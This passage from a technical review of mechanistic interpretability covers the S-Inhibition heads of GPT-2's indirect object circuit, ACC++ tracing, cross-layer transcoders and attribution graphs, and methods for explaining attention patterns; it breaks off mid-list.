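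Researchers can study the retrained models as language models with one fewer nonlinearity, but using them to learn about the original GPT-2 is riskier because the extra training changed more than the division. In the original GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other positions. In the retrained version it stays between about 300 and 500. The penalty on differences in σ encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it. They also found that the share of heads giving at least 30 per cent of their attention to the first token fell from 55 to 45 per cent. An explanation of attention patterns in one model may therefore not hold for the other.

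On the indirect object prompts, attribution patching gave very similar results in the original GPT-2 small, the control and the model without normalisation. This suggests that information about the names passes through similar layers and positions in all three, but it doesn't establish that the same heads have the same functions. Heimersheim says it is unknown whether findings about the model without normalisation hold for the original. A researcher who finds a circuit in that model would have to repeat the knockouts in the original before claiming to have explained GPT-2.

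Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation only from GPT-2 models and left newer families to future work. Kanavalau and colleagues also trained models from scratch while phasing it out, but none had more than 30 million parameters. They didn't test the extreme activations that occur in large modern models, and the three texts that broke GPT-2 XL suggest that a fixed scale is most likely to fail on such activations.

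## Why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do

A head's attention pattern determines which positions it reads from. At the final "to", the four S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2's indirect object circuit attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51, a pattern that was unexplained in 2022. The heads pick up information there about the repeated name and use it to steer the Name Movers towards "Mary". A full explanation has to identify what enters the query at "to", and what enters the key at the second "John" that distinguishes that token from all the others, including "Mary" and the first "John".

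### What path patching could have missed

Wang and colleagues found strong effects through the S-Inhibition heads' values, weaker effects through their keys and none through their queries. Through the keys, the three "fuzzy" heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) helped the model choose "Mary", while heads 0.1 and 3.0, which help through the values, had the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fuzzy heads amplify the position signal, but they don't explain why the effect of heads 0.1 and 3.0 reverses.

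The three-name prompts may have hidden a cause on the query side, because they keep the sentence's grammar. The experiment also tested only attention heads as senders, so it could have missed a query that comes from the token "to" itself, through its embedding and the MLPs, without any earlier head. Both explanations are inferences from the method, and Wang and colleagues tested neither. A useful check would be to measure how much attention the S-Inhibition heads give to the third name in a three-name prompt. If the weight stayed near 0.51, the heads would not need a repeated name to attend there.

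### Splitting a score into terms

Like the scores of head 10.7, those of an S-Inhibition head split into one term for every pair of components:

s(END, S2) = Σ_a Σ_b o_a(END)ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K o_b(S2)

Here o_a(END) is the output of component a at "to", and o_b(S2) is the output of component b at the second "John", each divided by the normalisation scale at its position. Head 8.6 has eight layers before it, each with twelve heads and one MLP. With the embedding, that makes 105 components and about 11,000 pairs.

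GPT-2's heads also add a constant vector to every query and another to every key, b_Q and b_K. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, write out the four terms that result:

s(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j + x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + b_Qᵀ b_K

The second and fourth terms don't depend on j, the position that receives the attention. They add the same amount c to every score, and the softmax cancels it:

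exp(s_j + c) / Σ_n exp(s_n + c) = exp(s_j) / Σ_n exp(s_n)

Scores of 102, 101 and 100 therefore give the same pattern as scores of 2, 1 and 0. The third term does affect the pattern, but it depends only on the key. It lets a head favour certain tokens whatever the current token is, so part of the head's attention may have no cause on the query side.

The same cancellation makes it risky to rank components by how much they add to a score. In this invented example, a head at the final "to" attends over four tokens, and each token's score is the sum of two terms. Term A responds to any name, while term B responds only to a repeated name.

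| | "Mary" | first "John" | second "John" | "store" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Term B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.783 | 0.005 |

A component affects attention to the extent that it raises one token's score relative to the others. Term A supplies three of the five points at the second "John", but it also adds three points to "Mary" and the first "John", so without it the head would still give the second "John" a weight of 0.71. Without term B, that weight would fall to 0.33.

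### The signal that the heads pass on

The first of the later studies explains what the S-Inhibition heads carry, not why they attend to the second "John". Wang and colleagues had expected the position signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that it encodes something else. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few active features from a learned dictionary.

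Layer 5 contains several of the Induction heads. When the features in this layer were set to zero one at a time, removing three of them clearly lowered the logit difference. All three seemed to be active on repeated tokens whose earlier mention came just before or after the word "and". This suggested that the signal records whether the repeated name was the first or second name in a phrase like "Mary and John".

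To test this without the dictionary, Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from two sets of altered sentences. The first set had different names and extra text at the beginning and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The second set changed only "and" to "alongside". They measured the remaining logit difference on a scale where setting these outputs to zero counts as 0 per cent. Outputs from the first set preserved 93 per cent, and those from the second only 43 per cent.

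This is strong evidence against the distance hypothesis, because the extra text changed the distance and did little harm. The effect of "alongside" also counts against a general label such as "second name in the sentence", which would not depend on the word between the names. But the replacement altered everything that layers 5 and 6 wrote at that position, and later heads use that output in both their keys and their values. So the experiment can't distinguish a change in what the S-Inhibition heads copy from a change in how strongly they attend. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge leaving the QK circuits unexplained.

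### Which directions a head uses

Franco and Crovella worked on the scores directly. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple pieces. For a head in GPT-2 small, it gives 64 pieces:

W_Qᵀ W_K = Σ_k λ_k u_k v_kᵀ

s(i, j) = Σ_k λ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j)

Each piece pairs one direction at the query position with one at the key position. It contributes a lot only if both vectors point strongly along their respective directions. (The researchers extend the matrix slightly to include the constants b_Q and b_K.)

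They found that a few pieces usually produce most of the score. They selected these pieces by discarding as noise the largest set whose contributions sum to zero or less. Across 256 indirect object prompts, S-Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six of its 64 pieces when it gave more than half its attention to one token. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one piece. Head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that has to check whether two whole tokens match.

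The selected directions work as a filter for finding which earlier heads matter. Nearly every earlier head affects a later head's score, but few write much in the directions the later head uses. Franco and Crovella started at the three Name Movers, kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied 70 per cent of the filtered contributions, and repeated the procedure from each of those heads. They needed only one run of the model per prompt and no comparison prompts.

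This trace covers the attention of head 8.6 itself, and one contributor is head 2.8, which is not in the 2022 circuit and attends to the verb, such as "gave". A head that attends to the verb would have much the same output on a three-name prompt, so path patching would probably have missed it. This fits the idea that the comparison prompts hid a grammatical cause, but it doesn't establish that head 2.8 supplies the missing query.

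The traced signals affect the model's behaviour. Removing a signal from the residual stream usually lowered the logit difference, and strengthening the signal usually raised it, although the edits barely changed the direction of the residual vector. Franco and Crovella identified which heads influence the attention of head 8.6, and through how many directions, but they left MLPs out of the trace and mostly did not determine what information those directions represent.

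### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed this idea into a method called ACC++. It improves on an earlier method, ACC, short for attention-causal communication. To explain why a head attends from one token to another, ACC++ works as follows:

1. Split the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of all earlier components, including MLPs and the embedding.
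2. Split each output again along the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. Head 8.6 has about 6,700 of them.
3. Calculate how much each candidate contributes to the score of every token, and from this how much it contributes to the attention weight in question.
4. Remove the candidates in order of importance, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.
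5. Do the same for the key side. Here a candidate has to go from every position at once, because all the keys compete.

For this task, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 divided by the number of tokens that the head can attend to, which gives 0.18 for the 14 tokens of the example sentence. They acknowledge that this choice is a rule of thumb, and a lower threshold produces larger circuits.

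The third step takes the competition between tokens into account. It uses integrated gradients, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for MLPs, here with a number t that grows from 0 to 1:

importance of i = ∫ p_s(t) [C_is − Σ_j C_ij p_j(t)] dt

C_ij is what candidate i adds to the score of token j, s is the token whose attention needs explaining, and p_j(t) is the attention on token j when all scores are multiplied by t. The bracket compares what the candidate adds to the score of s with what it adds on average, so it is zero if the candidate adds the same amount to every token's score.

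In the four-token example, this formula gives term A an importance of 0.086 and term B 0.447. They add up to 0.533, the difference between the actual weight of 0.783 and the 0.25 that an even split would give. This reverses the ranking by raw score, which put term A first.

Franco and colleagues build a circuit by starting with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and tracing back from one head to the next. The older ACC method selected components and directions separately and did not work with the softmax itself. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, its circuits averaged 205 nodes and 639 connections. The newer ACC++ reduced these averages to 85 nodes and 154 connections, and most of its signals use a single direction. The smaller circuits still explain the attention, in that removing their signals pushes the attention weight below the threshold.

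ACC++ needs no comparison prompt, which helps explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do. It measures a signal against its absence instead of against a sentence with the same grammar, so grammatical information doesn't cancel out. But a circuit may then include signals that would be present in almost any sentence.

To find out what the signals mean, Franco and colleagues collected 13,406 of them from GPT-2's circuits for 100 prompts. For each signal, a language model read passages of ordinary text in which the signal was strong and wrote a short description of it. A language model then judged whether the description fitted those passages and some random ones. The researchers counted a signal as interpretable if its description fitted the strong passages significantly more often than the random ones. In GPT-2, 63 per cent of signals counted as interpretable, compared with 50 per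 cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google. The test is fairly lenient, because a vague description can pass it. The researchers say that it separates signals from noise but doesn't fully measure how good a description is.

### Two mechanisms for two name orders

The circuits also depend on which name comes first. Wang and colleagues mixed both orders in their prompts and reported averages. Franco and colleagues traced every prompt separately and grouped the circuits by their overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, while the 15 sentence templates made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the wording of the template mattered more.

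Most of the heads received similar signals in both groups, but the Name Mover 9.9 did not. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is "Kelly", the second name in the pair. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to". The match raises the attention score of "Kelly", so head 9.9 attends to it.

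This mechanism can't work when the right answer comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". In that case, head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure, which are described much more vaguely.

The finding for "Jack and Kelly" agrees well with Kissane and colleagues' result, since the second item in the pair is the name after "and". Two methods suggest that the position signal is about a name's place in the pair. This also means that a single diagram of the circuit averages over two ways of reaching the answer.

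Franco and colleagues explain in detail why a Name Mover, which receives its signal from head 8.6, attends where it does. They don't explain in the same detail why head 8.6 attends to the second "Jack". ACC++ can trace that attention too, but it doesn't analyse what happens inside MLPs. It can identify an MLP as the source of a signal but not what caused the MLP to write it. If an MLP converts "this name has occurred before" into a signal that increases attention to the second "Jack" through its key, the trace stops at that MLP.

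### A preposition and a repeated name

The most direct answer comes from Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, who decomposed the weights of GPT-2 small. They approximate each weight matrix by many small components. A component reads the amount of its input that lies along one direction v and writes that amount along another direction u:

output = g × (v · x) × u

The switch g is 1 for the few tokens where the component is active and 0 elsewhere. During training, each switch also has to indicate a feature of the residual stream, which makes the components more likely to have a recognisable meaning. Cao and colleagues trained the decomposition on two billion tokens of ordinary text, without any information about the indirect object circuit. The decomposition has 6,144 components for each of 72 matrices, with about 32 active per matrix at any token.

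They then examined head 8.6 on the original sentence about Mary and John. For each pair of active components, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix, they calculated how much it adds to the score between "to" and the second "John":

contribution = |(v_a · x_END)(v_b · x_S2)(u_a · u_b)| / 8

The 8 is the constant by which GPT-2 divides its attention scores, and only the parts of u_a and u_b that belong to head 8.6 are included. One pair contributed strongly. Its query component is active on prepositions, such as "to", and its key component is active on names and pronouns, more strongly when they have occurred before.

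This suggests that head 8.6 follows a simple rule of attending from a preposition to a repeated name. The first "John" doesn't qualify, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the name has not been repeated at that point. When a prompt repeats both names, S-Inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the other name, which also fits the rule.

The formula alone would be weak evidence, because it measures what a pair contributes at one token but not at the others. A pair that responds equally to all names would also rank highly, like term A in the invented example. Cao and colleagues therefore deleted the two components from the weights and recomputed the whole attention pattern, including the softmax. Attention from "to" to the second "John" fell substantially. This is good evidence that the pair helps cause the attention, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from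 the response to names in general and how much from the stronger response to repeated ones.

A "preposition" query could also explain why Wang and colleagues found no effect when they patched paths through the queries. The final "to" is the same in the original and three-name prompts, so this part of the query would barely change. The repetition affects the key, where they did find some influence. But Cao and colleagues did not study the three-name prompts, so nobody has checked this explanation directly.

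### How far the explanation reaches

The account covers one of the four S-Inhibition heads, on one sentence. Heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 may use the same rule, but they may also respond to other properties of the sentence. A mechanism found on a single prompt may also depend on details that have nothing to do with the task. In their analysis of Name Mover 9.6, Cao and colleagues found components that promote female names and suppress male ones, but none specific to "Mary". These components help the model choose between Mary and John, but they could not help it choose between two male names, such as Justin and Daniel.

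The labels are also broad. Cao and colleagues found many components that seem to have the same meaning, although only a few of them matter, and they suspect that some have a more specific function not yet discovered. The label "preposition" may be incomplete in this way. Taken literally, it implies that head 8.6 will attend to repeated names from words such as "with" or "from", even in sentences that don't describe giving, which would be easy to test.

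How the key component receives information about repetition is less certain. Cao and colleagues state that it takes input from Duplicate Token head 3.0 and Induction head 5.5, but their detailed analysis demonstrates these links for components of the value matrix, one of which shares its switch with the key component. Components that share a switch are active on the same tokens, but each reads along its own direction, so evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the other. Cao and colleagues also calculated the links between heads without including the layer normalisation between them or tracing routes through MLPs.

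The older path-patching results are a further reason for caution. If head 3.0 supplied the signal that draws attention to the second "John", removing its influence on the keys should make the model worse at choosing "Mary". Wang and colleagues found the opposite. The two results could both be true, because the 2022 experiment patched the keys of all four S-Inhibition heads together and measured the final logit difference, while the decomposition concerns the attention of head 8.6 alone. Patching the path from head 3.0 to the keys of head 8.6 and measuring the attention weight directly would show whether they disagree.

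## Replacing MLPs with sparse features, and what the replacement misses

An ACC++ trace stops at an MLP. Researchers can continue it by replacing the MLP with a larger but more readable approximation. Ameisen and colleagues replaced MLPs this way in March 2025 for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

### Features in place of neurons

Single neurons are awkward units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. A transcoder replaces the neurons with features. Each feature has an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d. From the MLP's input x it computes an activation

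a = JumpReLU(e · x)

and adds a × d to the estimated output. JumpReLU keeps a number that exceeds a threshold and turns any other number into zero. To label a feature, researchers read passages in which it is active and look at which tokens it makes more likely.

A standard transcoder covers one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The estimate for layer ℓ therefore adds up contributions from many layers:

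ŷ_ℓ = Σ W(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

Here a_ℓ′ lists the feature activations at layer ℓ′, and W(ℓ′→ℓ) holds the features' decoder vectors for layer ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimated and real MLP outputs, and penalises active features.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations, because models often amplify the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", standard transcoders gave a path through seven consecutive "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1.

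The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which an average of 235 were active. The normalised reconstruction error, which is zero for a perfect copy, was 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku.

### Building an attribution graph

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues explain such a completion in five steps:

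1. *Substitute features.* Run the model on the prompt, record the input to every MLP, and compute which features are active. These features stand in for the neurons.
2. *Freeze.* Hold all attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.
3. *Add error nodes.* At each token and layer, subtract the estimated MLP output from the real one and keep the difference as a constant.
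4. *Compute linear effects.* The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold, so the direct effect of feature s on feature t is a_s × w(s→t). The weight w adds up all routes from the decoder of s to the encoder of t, along the residual stream and through the frozen heads. The effects on t from all earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes add up to the number that t compares with its threshold.
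5. *Prune.* Estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. Keep the nodes that supply about 80 per cent of the influence, then the edges that carry about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 of the edges.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand. In the acronym graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these letter features promote "DAG". "National" has little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention patterns, which the second step leaves unexplained.

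### What the error nodes absorb

Because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder gets wrong, the graph matches the model on its own prompt however poor the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP computes

max(0, x) + max(0, x − 2)

and the transcoder has learned only the first term. On a prompt where x is 3, the MLP outputs 4, the transcoder outputs 3, and the error node supplies the missing 1. A transcoder with no features at all would match equally well, with an error of 4. The match fails once the input changes. If x rises to 5, the MLP outputs 8, but the transcoder and the old error add up to only 6.

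A harder test is to drop the error nodes and use the transcoder's estimates at every layer, while attention and normalisation run as usual, so that early errors affect everything later. In this test, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on easier tokens, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary text.

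They also use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. In an invented graph, the output gets three quarters of its input from a feature F and one quarter from an error node. F gets half its input from the prompt's tokens and half from another error node. The *replacement score* counts only influence that runs from the tokens to the output through features:

0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375

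The *completeness score* takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, and averages these shares according to each node's influence on the output:

(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.75) = 0.64

Partial explanations therefore count towards completeness. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model continues with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Standard transcoders scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement. They accounted for most of the direct inputs to important nodes, but far fewer of their paths led all the way back to the prompt.

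Some graphs are much worse, such as one from Ameisen and colleagues in which Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They point out that such text is unlike most of the transcoder's training data. This limits the method's use for investigating attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which often involve deliberately unusual prompts.

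*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion study of Haiku, estimates that its graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is subjective, and the published examples come from the successes. The graphs can fail because of error nodes, but also because frozen attention hides the decisive step or because the graphs omit inactive features. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and a familiar name switches them off. The model then answers partly because these features are off, but a graph of the answer doesn't show them.

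### Equal outputs, different mechanisms

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could compute its outputs differently from the MLPs, because it is trained to produce accurate outputs with few active features, not to reproduce the MLPs' intermediate steps.

Training particularly encourages cross-layer transcoders to skip steps, because the penalty on a feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes to four layers with a strength of 1 each, the joined vector has a length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of 4. An early feature can therefore supply a late result at a small penalty, even if the original model works it out in stages. In the Copenhagen example, standard transcoders showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other across layers, and the cross-layer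 graph left this out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoder is unfaithful here if the original model also uses this reinforcement.

Arithmetic raises a similar problem. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph includes a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum. But other research suggests that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like small models that learn modular addition. In a joint review with other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that attribution graphs don't seem to recover this structure, and conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric patterns into separate cases. They also describe the graphs as execution traces, which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

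Their review re-examines the greater-than task in GPT-2, which Hanna and colleagues had explained through MLP neurons whose combined output approximates the comparison. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a graph for a prompt about a war that lasted "from the year 1711 to 17". Some features were active only when the start year ended in a number close to 11, and some favoured large numbers whatever the start year. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The reviewers think some features are probably narrow because of the way sparse transcoders learn, in which case part of what a graph shows about an MLP is a product of the method.

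### Checking a graph against the model

Researchers test whether a graph describes the original model by changing some features' contributions in that model and comparing the results with those predicted from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that promote the name of a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step.

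Interventions on the addition problem also supported the view that Haiku computes the last digit and the rough size on separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, changing the last digit but keeping the correct tens digit. Features may therefore identify real divisions in a computation even if they misrepresent its geometry.

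Ameisen and colleagues also tested the small model on 20 prompts by removing every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measuring how much later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. In another test, they made the same small changes in the original model and in the version with frozen values and error nodes. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are one reason.

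Some of the agreement in such experiments is guaranteed. The researchers keep attention patterns fixed and hold the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer. Within those layers, a feature's direct effect on another feature has to match the graph, because both come from the same weights. The graph can fail only in its predictions of the knock-on effects in later layers and in the final answer. For these predictions, the case studies usually test whole groups of features and the direction of their effects. The researchers often have to push features to a negative multiple of their original activation to change the answer, and they generally choose the range of layers where the effect is largest. The experiments therefore support the broad steps in a graph much better than its individual edges.

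### Circuits made of neurons

Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, takes about 210 hours on an H100, a common AI processor. They estimate 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that researchers can often trace circuits through the original neurons instead.

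They think earlier comparisons underestimated neurons by using the MLP's output, after W_out has mixed the neurons together. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the values just before this mixing are more natural units. Circuits made from these values were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues rank the neurons by the slope of the logit difference, with these parts frozen:

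| Operation | In the model | In the slope calculation |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x_i / √(ε + mean of x²) | x_i / recorded denominator |
| SiLU | x_i × f(x_i), with f between 0 and 1 | x_i × recorded value of f(x_i) |
| Attention | Σ_k A_qk v_k | Σ_k (recorded A_qk) v_k |

In the last row, A_qk is the attention from token q to token k, and v_k is the information the head takes from token k. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, the researchers also halve the slope, so that the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer.

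One test of the method used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like" rather than "likes". With all but about 200 neurons set to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Setting those 200 to their average values instead removed nearly all of the preference. These circuits were about as small as circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders. They also need no error nodes, because the neurons are parts of the MLP itself and there is nothing to reconstruct. But the attention heads run as normal, so the test gives little evidence about what the heads contribute.

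Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as the features in Haiku. Changing the activations of five groups altered the top answer as expected, but changing the "state" group did not. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The full circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily, and the researchers removed 12 neurons from them by hand.

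*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. The paper examined 13 openly available transcoders and counted a feature as a copy if its encoder and decoder both pointed in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. These "neuron features" were a minority of all features but made up over half of the feature activations in late layers. In the Gemma family, this share rose from 58 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model. Neuron features were much less common in early layers.

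Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how MLPs and their transcoders respond to small changes in input, and found that the neuron features accounted for most of the similarity. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the remaining features scored only 0.05. This is direct evidence that a transcoder trained to reproduce an MLP's outputs can respond to changes in input quite differently from the MLP.

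Retraining gave a similar result. Two transcoders with 32,000 features each, trained from different random starting points, shared about 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were neuron features. With a million features each, they shared 22,000, of which 10,500 were neuron features. Making the transcoders about thirty times larger only roughly doubled the number of shared features.

Transcoders still have advantages over neurons. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature or neuron contained the phrase. It did for 76 per cent of the features and almost none of the neurons. Neurons also had less consistent meanings at moderate activations than at their strongest. On a prompt about the Russian word for "red", Gemma used three neurons that each respond to several things, while transcoder features combined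 neurons into a clearer signal for the colour.

Whether the model uses these clearer features is less certain. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that researchers may be able to describe a feature well in words even if the network doesn't use it. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model truly represents the phrase and colour features. Their test covers small changes but not larger interventions, and their main results concern standard transcoders. In two small models, they found that cross-layer features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less, but they call this evidence preliminary. It is therefore unclear how many of the features in the Haiku graphs correspond to neurons.

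In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the transcoders, training cross-layer transcoders on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B. Their method keeps the 360 strongest features per token across the whole model, instead of the ten strongest in each layer, so it can use more features in the middle layers, which are hardest to reproduce.

| Method | Active features per token | Variance left unexplained |
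|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% |
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 27.64% |
| 360 features shared across layers | 360 | 27.07% |

Most of the improvement over JumpReLU came from holding the number of active features constant, and sharing them across layers added only about half a percentage point. The fixed allocation left more than 40 per cent of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, and sharing reduced that figure by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Zhuo and colleagues also report higher replacement and completeness scores, so features account for more of the influence in their graphs.

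Better reconstruction doesn't always improve a graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that adding a direct linear connection to standard transcoders lowered their reconstruction error in GPT-2 but generally didn't raise their replacement scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and added a trained linear correction. Their method reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a larger reconstruction error, but graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made from some of the transcoders.

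These scores don't measure whether the features compute the output in the same steps as the model. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder, the last layer averages only 0.9 active features of its own, because features from earlier layers supply much of its output. A graph can therefore attribute the last MLP's output to features that read the residual stream many layers earlier.

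## Circuit tracing with fixed attention patterns and the methods that explain them

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as constants. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a standard way to divide the work, in which researchers first explain the model's behaviour given its attention patterns and then explain the patterns. Their graphs covered only the first part, which for many prompts left out the crux of the computation, so *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a method for explaining the patterns.

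### Two graphs without the decisive step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the "Sally" logit. The edge is accurate, since the model did copy the name from there, but anyone could guess this from the prompt. The graph doesn't show why heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad".

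A second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph shows a direct edge from "B" features at the letter B in the question to the logit for "B". The model has to use the fact that the war ended in 1945 to choose this option, but this edge does not involve dates.

In both cases, the graph left out the features' influence on the attention patterns because those patterns were frozen. Each edge also sums the contributions of all the heads that connect two features, so the graph doesn't show which heads to investigate.

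Freezing is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) both freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scales. The second paper extends attribution graphs to a model that also processes images.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues start from the attention score, before the softmax. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of active features, plus a constant b and an error e:

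x = Σ_a f_a v_a + b + e

Here f_a is the activation of feature a and v_a is its direction in the residual stream. Putting such a sum into the formula for the score gives one term for every pair of features:

s = Σ_a Σ_c f_a g_c (v_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_c) + terms that involve a constant or an error

The f_a are activations at the attending position, and the g_c are activations at the attended position. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions and list them by size. The analyses of the S-Inhibition heads split scores similarly, but into component outputs or directions in the weights. The advantage of features is that researchers can often label them before looking at any head. If normalisation comes before the head, the method uses a linear approximation of it and so doesn't explain what determines its scale.

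Earlier researchers computed QK attributions for heads in the indirect object circuit, but they knew from the 2022 study which heads to examine. On a new prompt, researchers first have to find the heads that matter.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

For this, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. Suppose source feature s has activation a_s and target feature t has activation a_t. The *head loading* of head h is

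a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) × A_h(t, s)

where W_O and W_V are the head's own matrices and A_h(t, s) is the attention it gives from the target's position to the source's. As an invented example, let a_s be 2 and a_t be 3. A head with a value of 0.5 in the bracket and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. Another head with a value of 1 in the bracket but an attention weight of only 0.1 has a loading of 0.6. The first head carries most of the edge, so its QK attributions are the ones to read.

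This calculation doesn't work well on a graph made from transcoders, because two connected features can be many layers apart, and information may pass through heads in several layers between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any one of them or bypass them all, so there are 13 options per layer and 28,561 possible paths over four layers. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

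Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to break up these chains:

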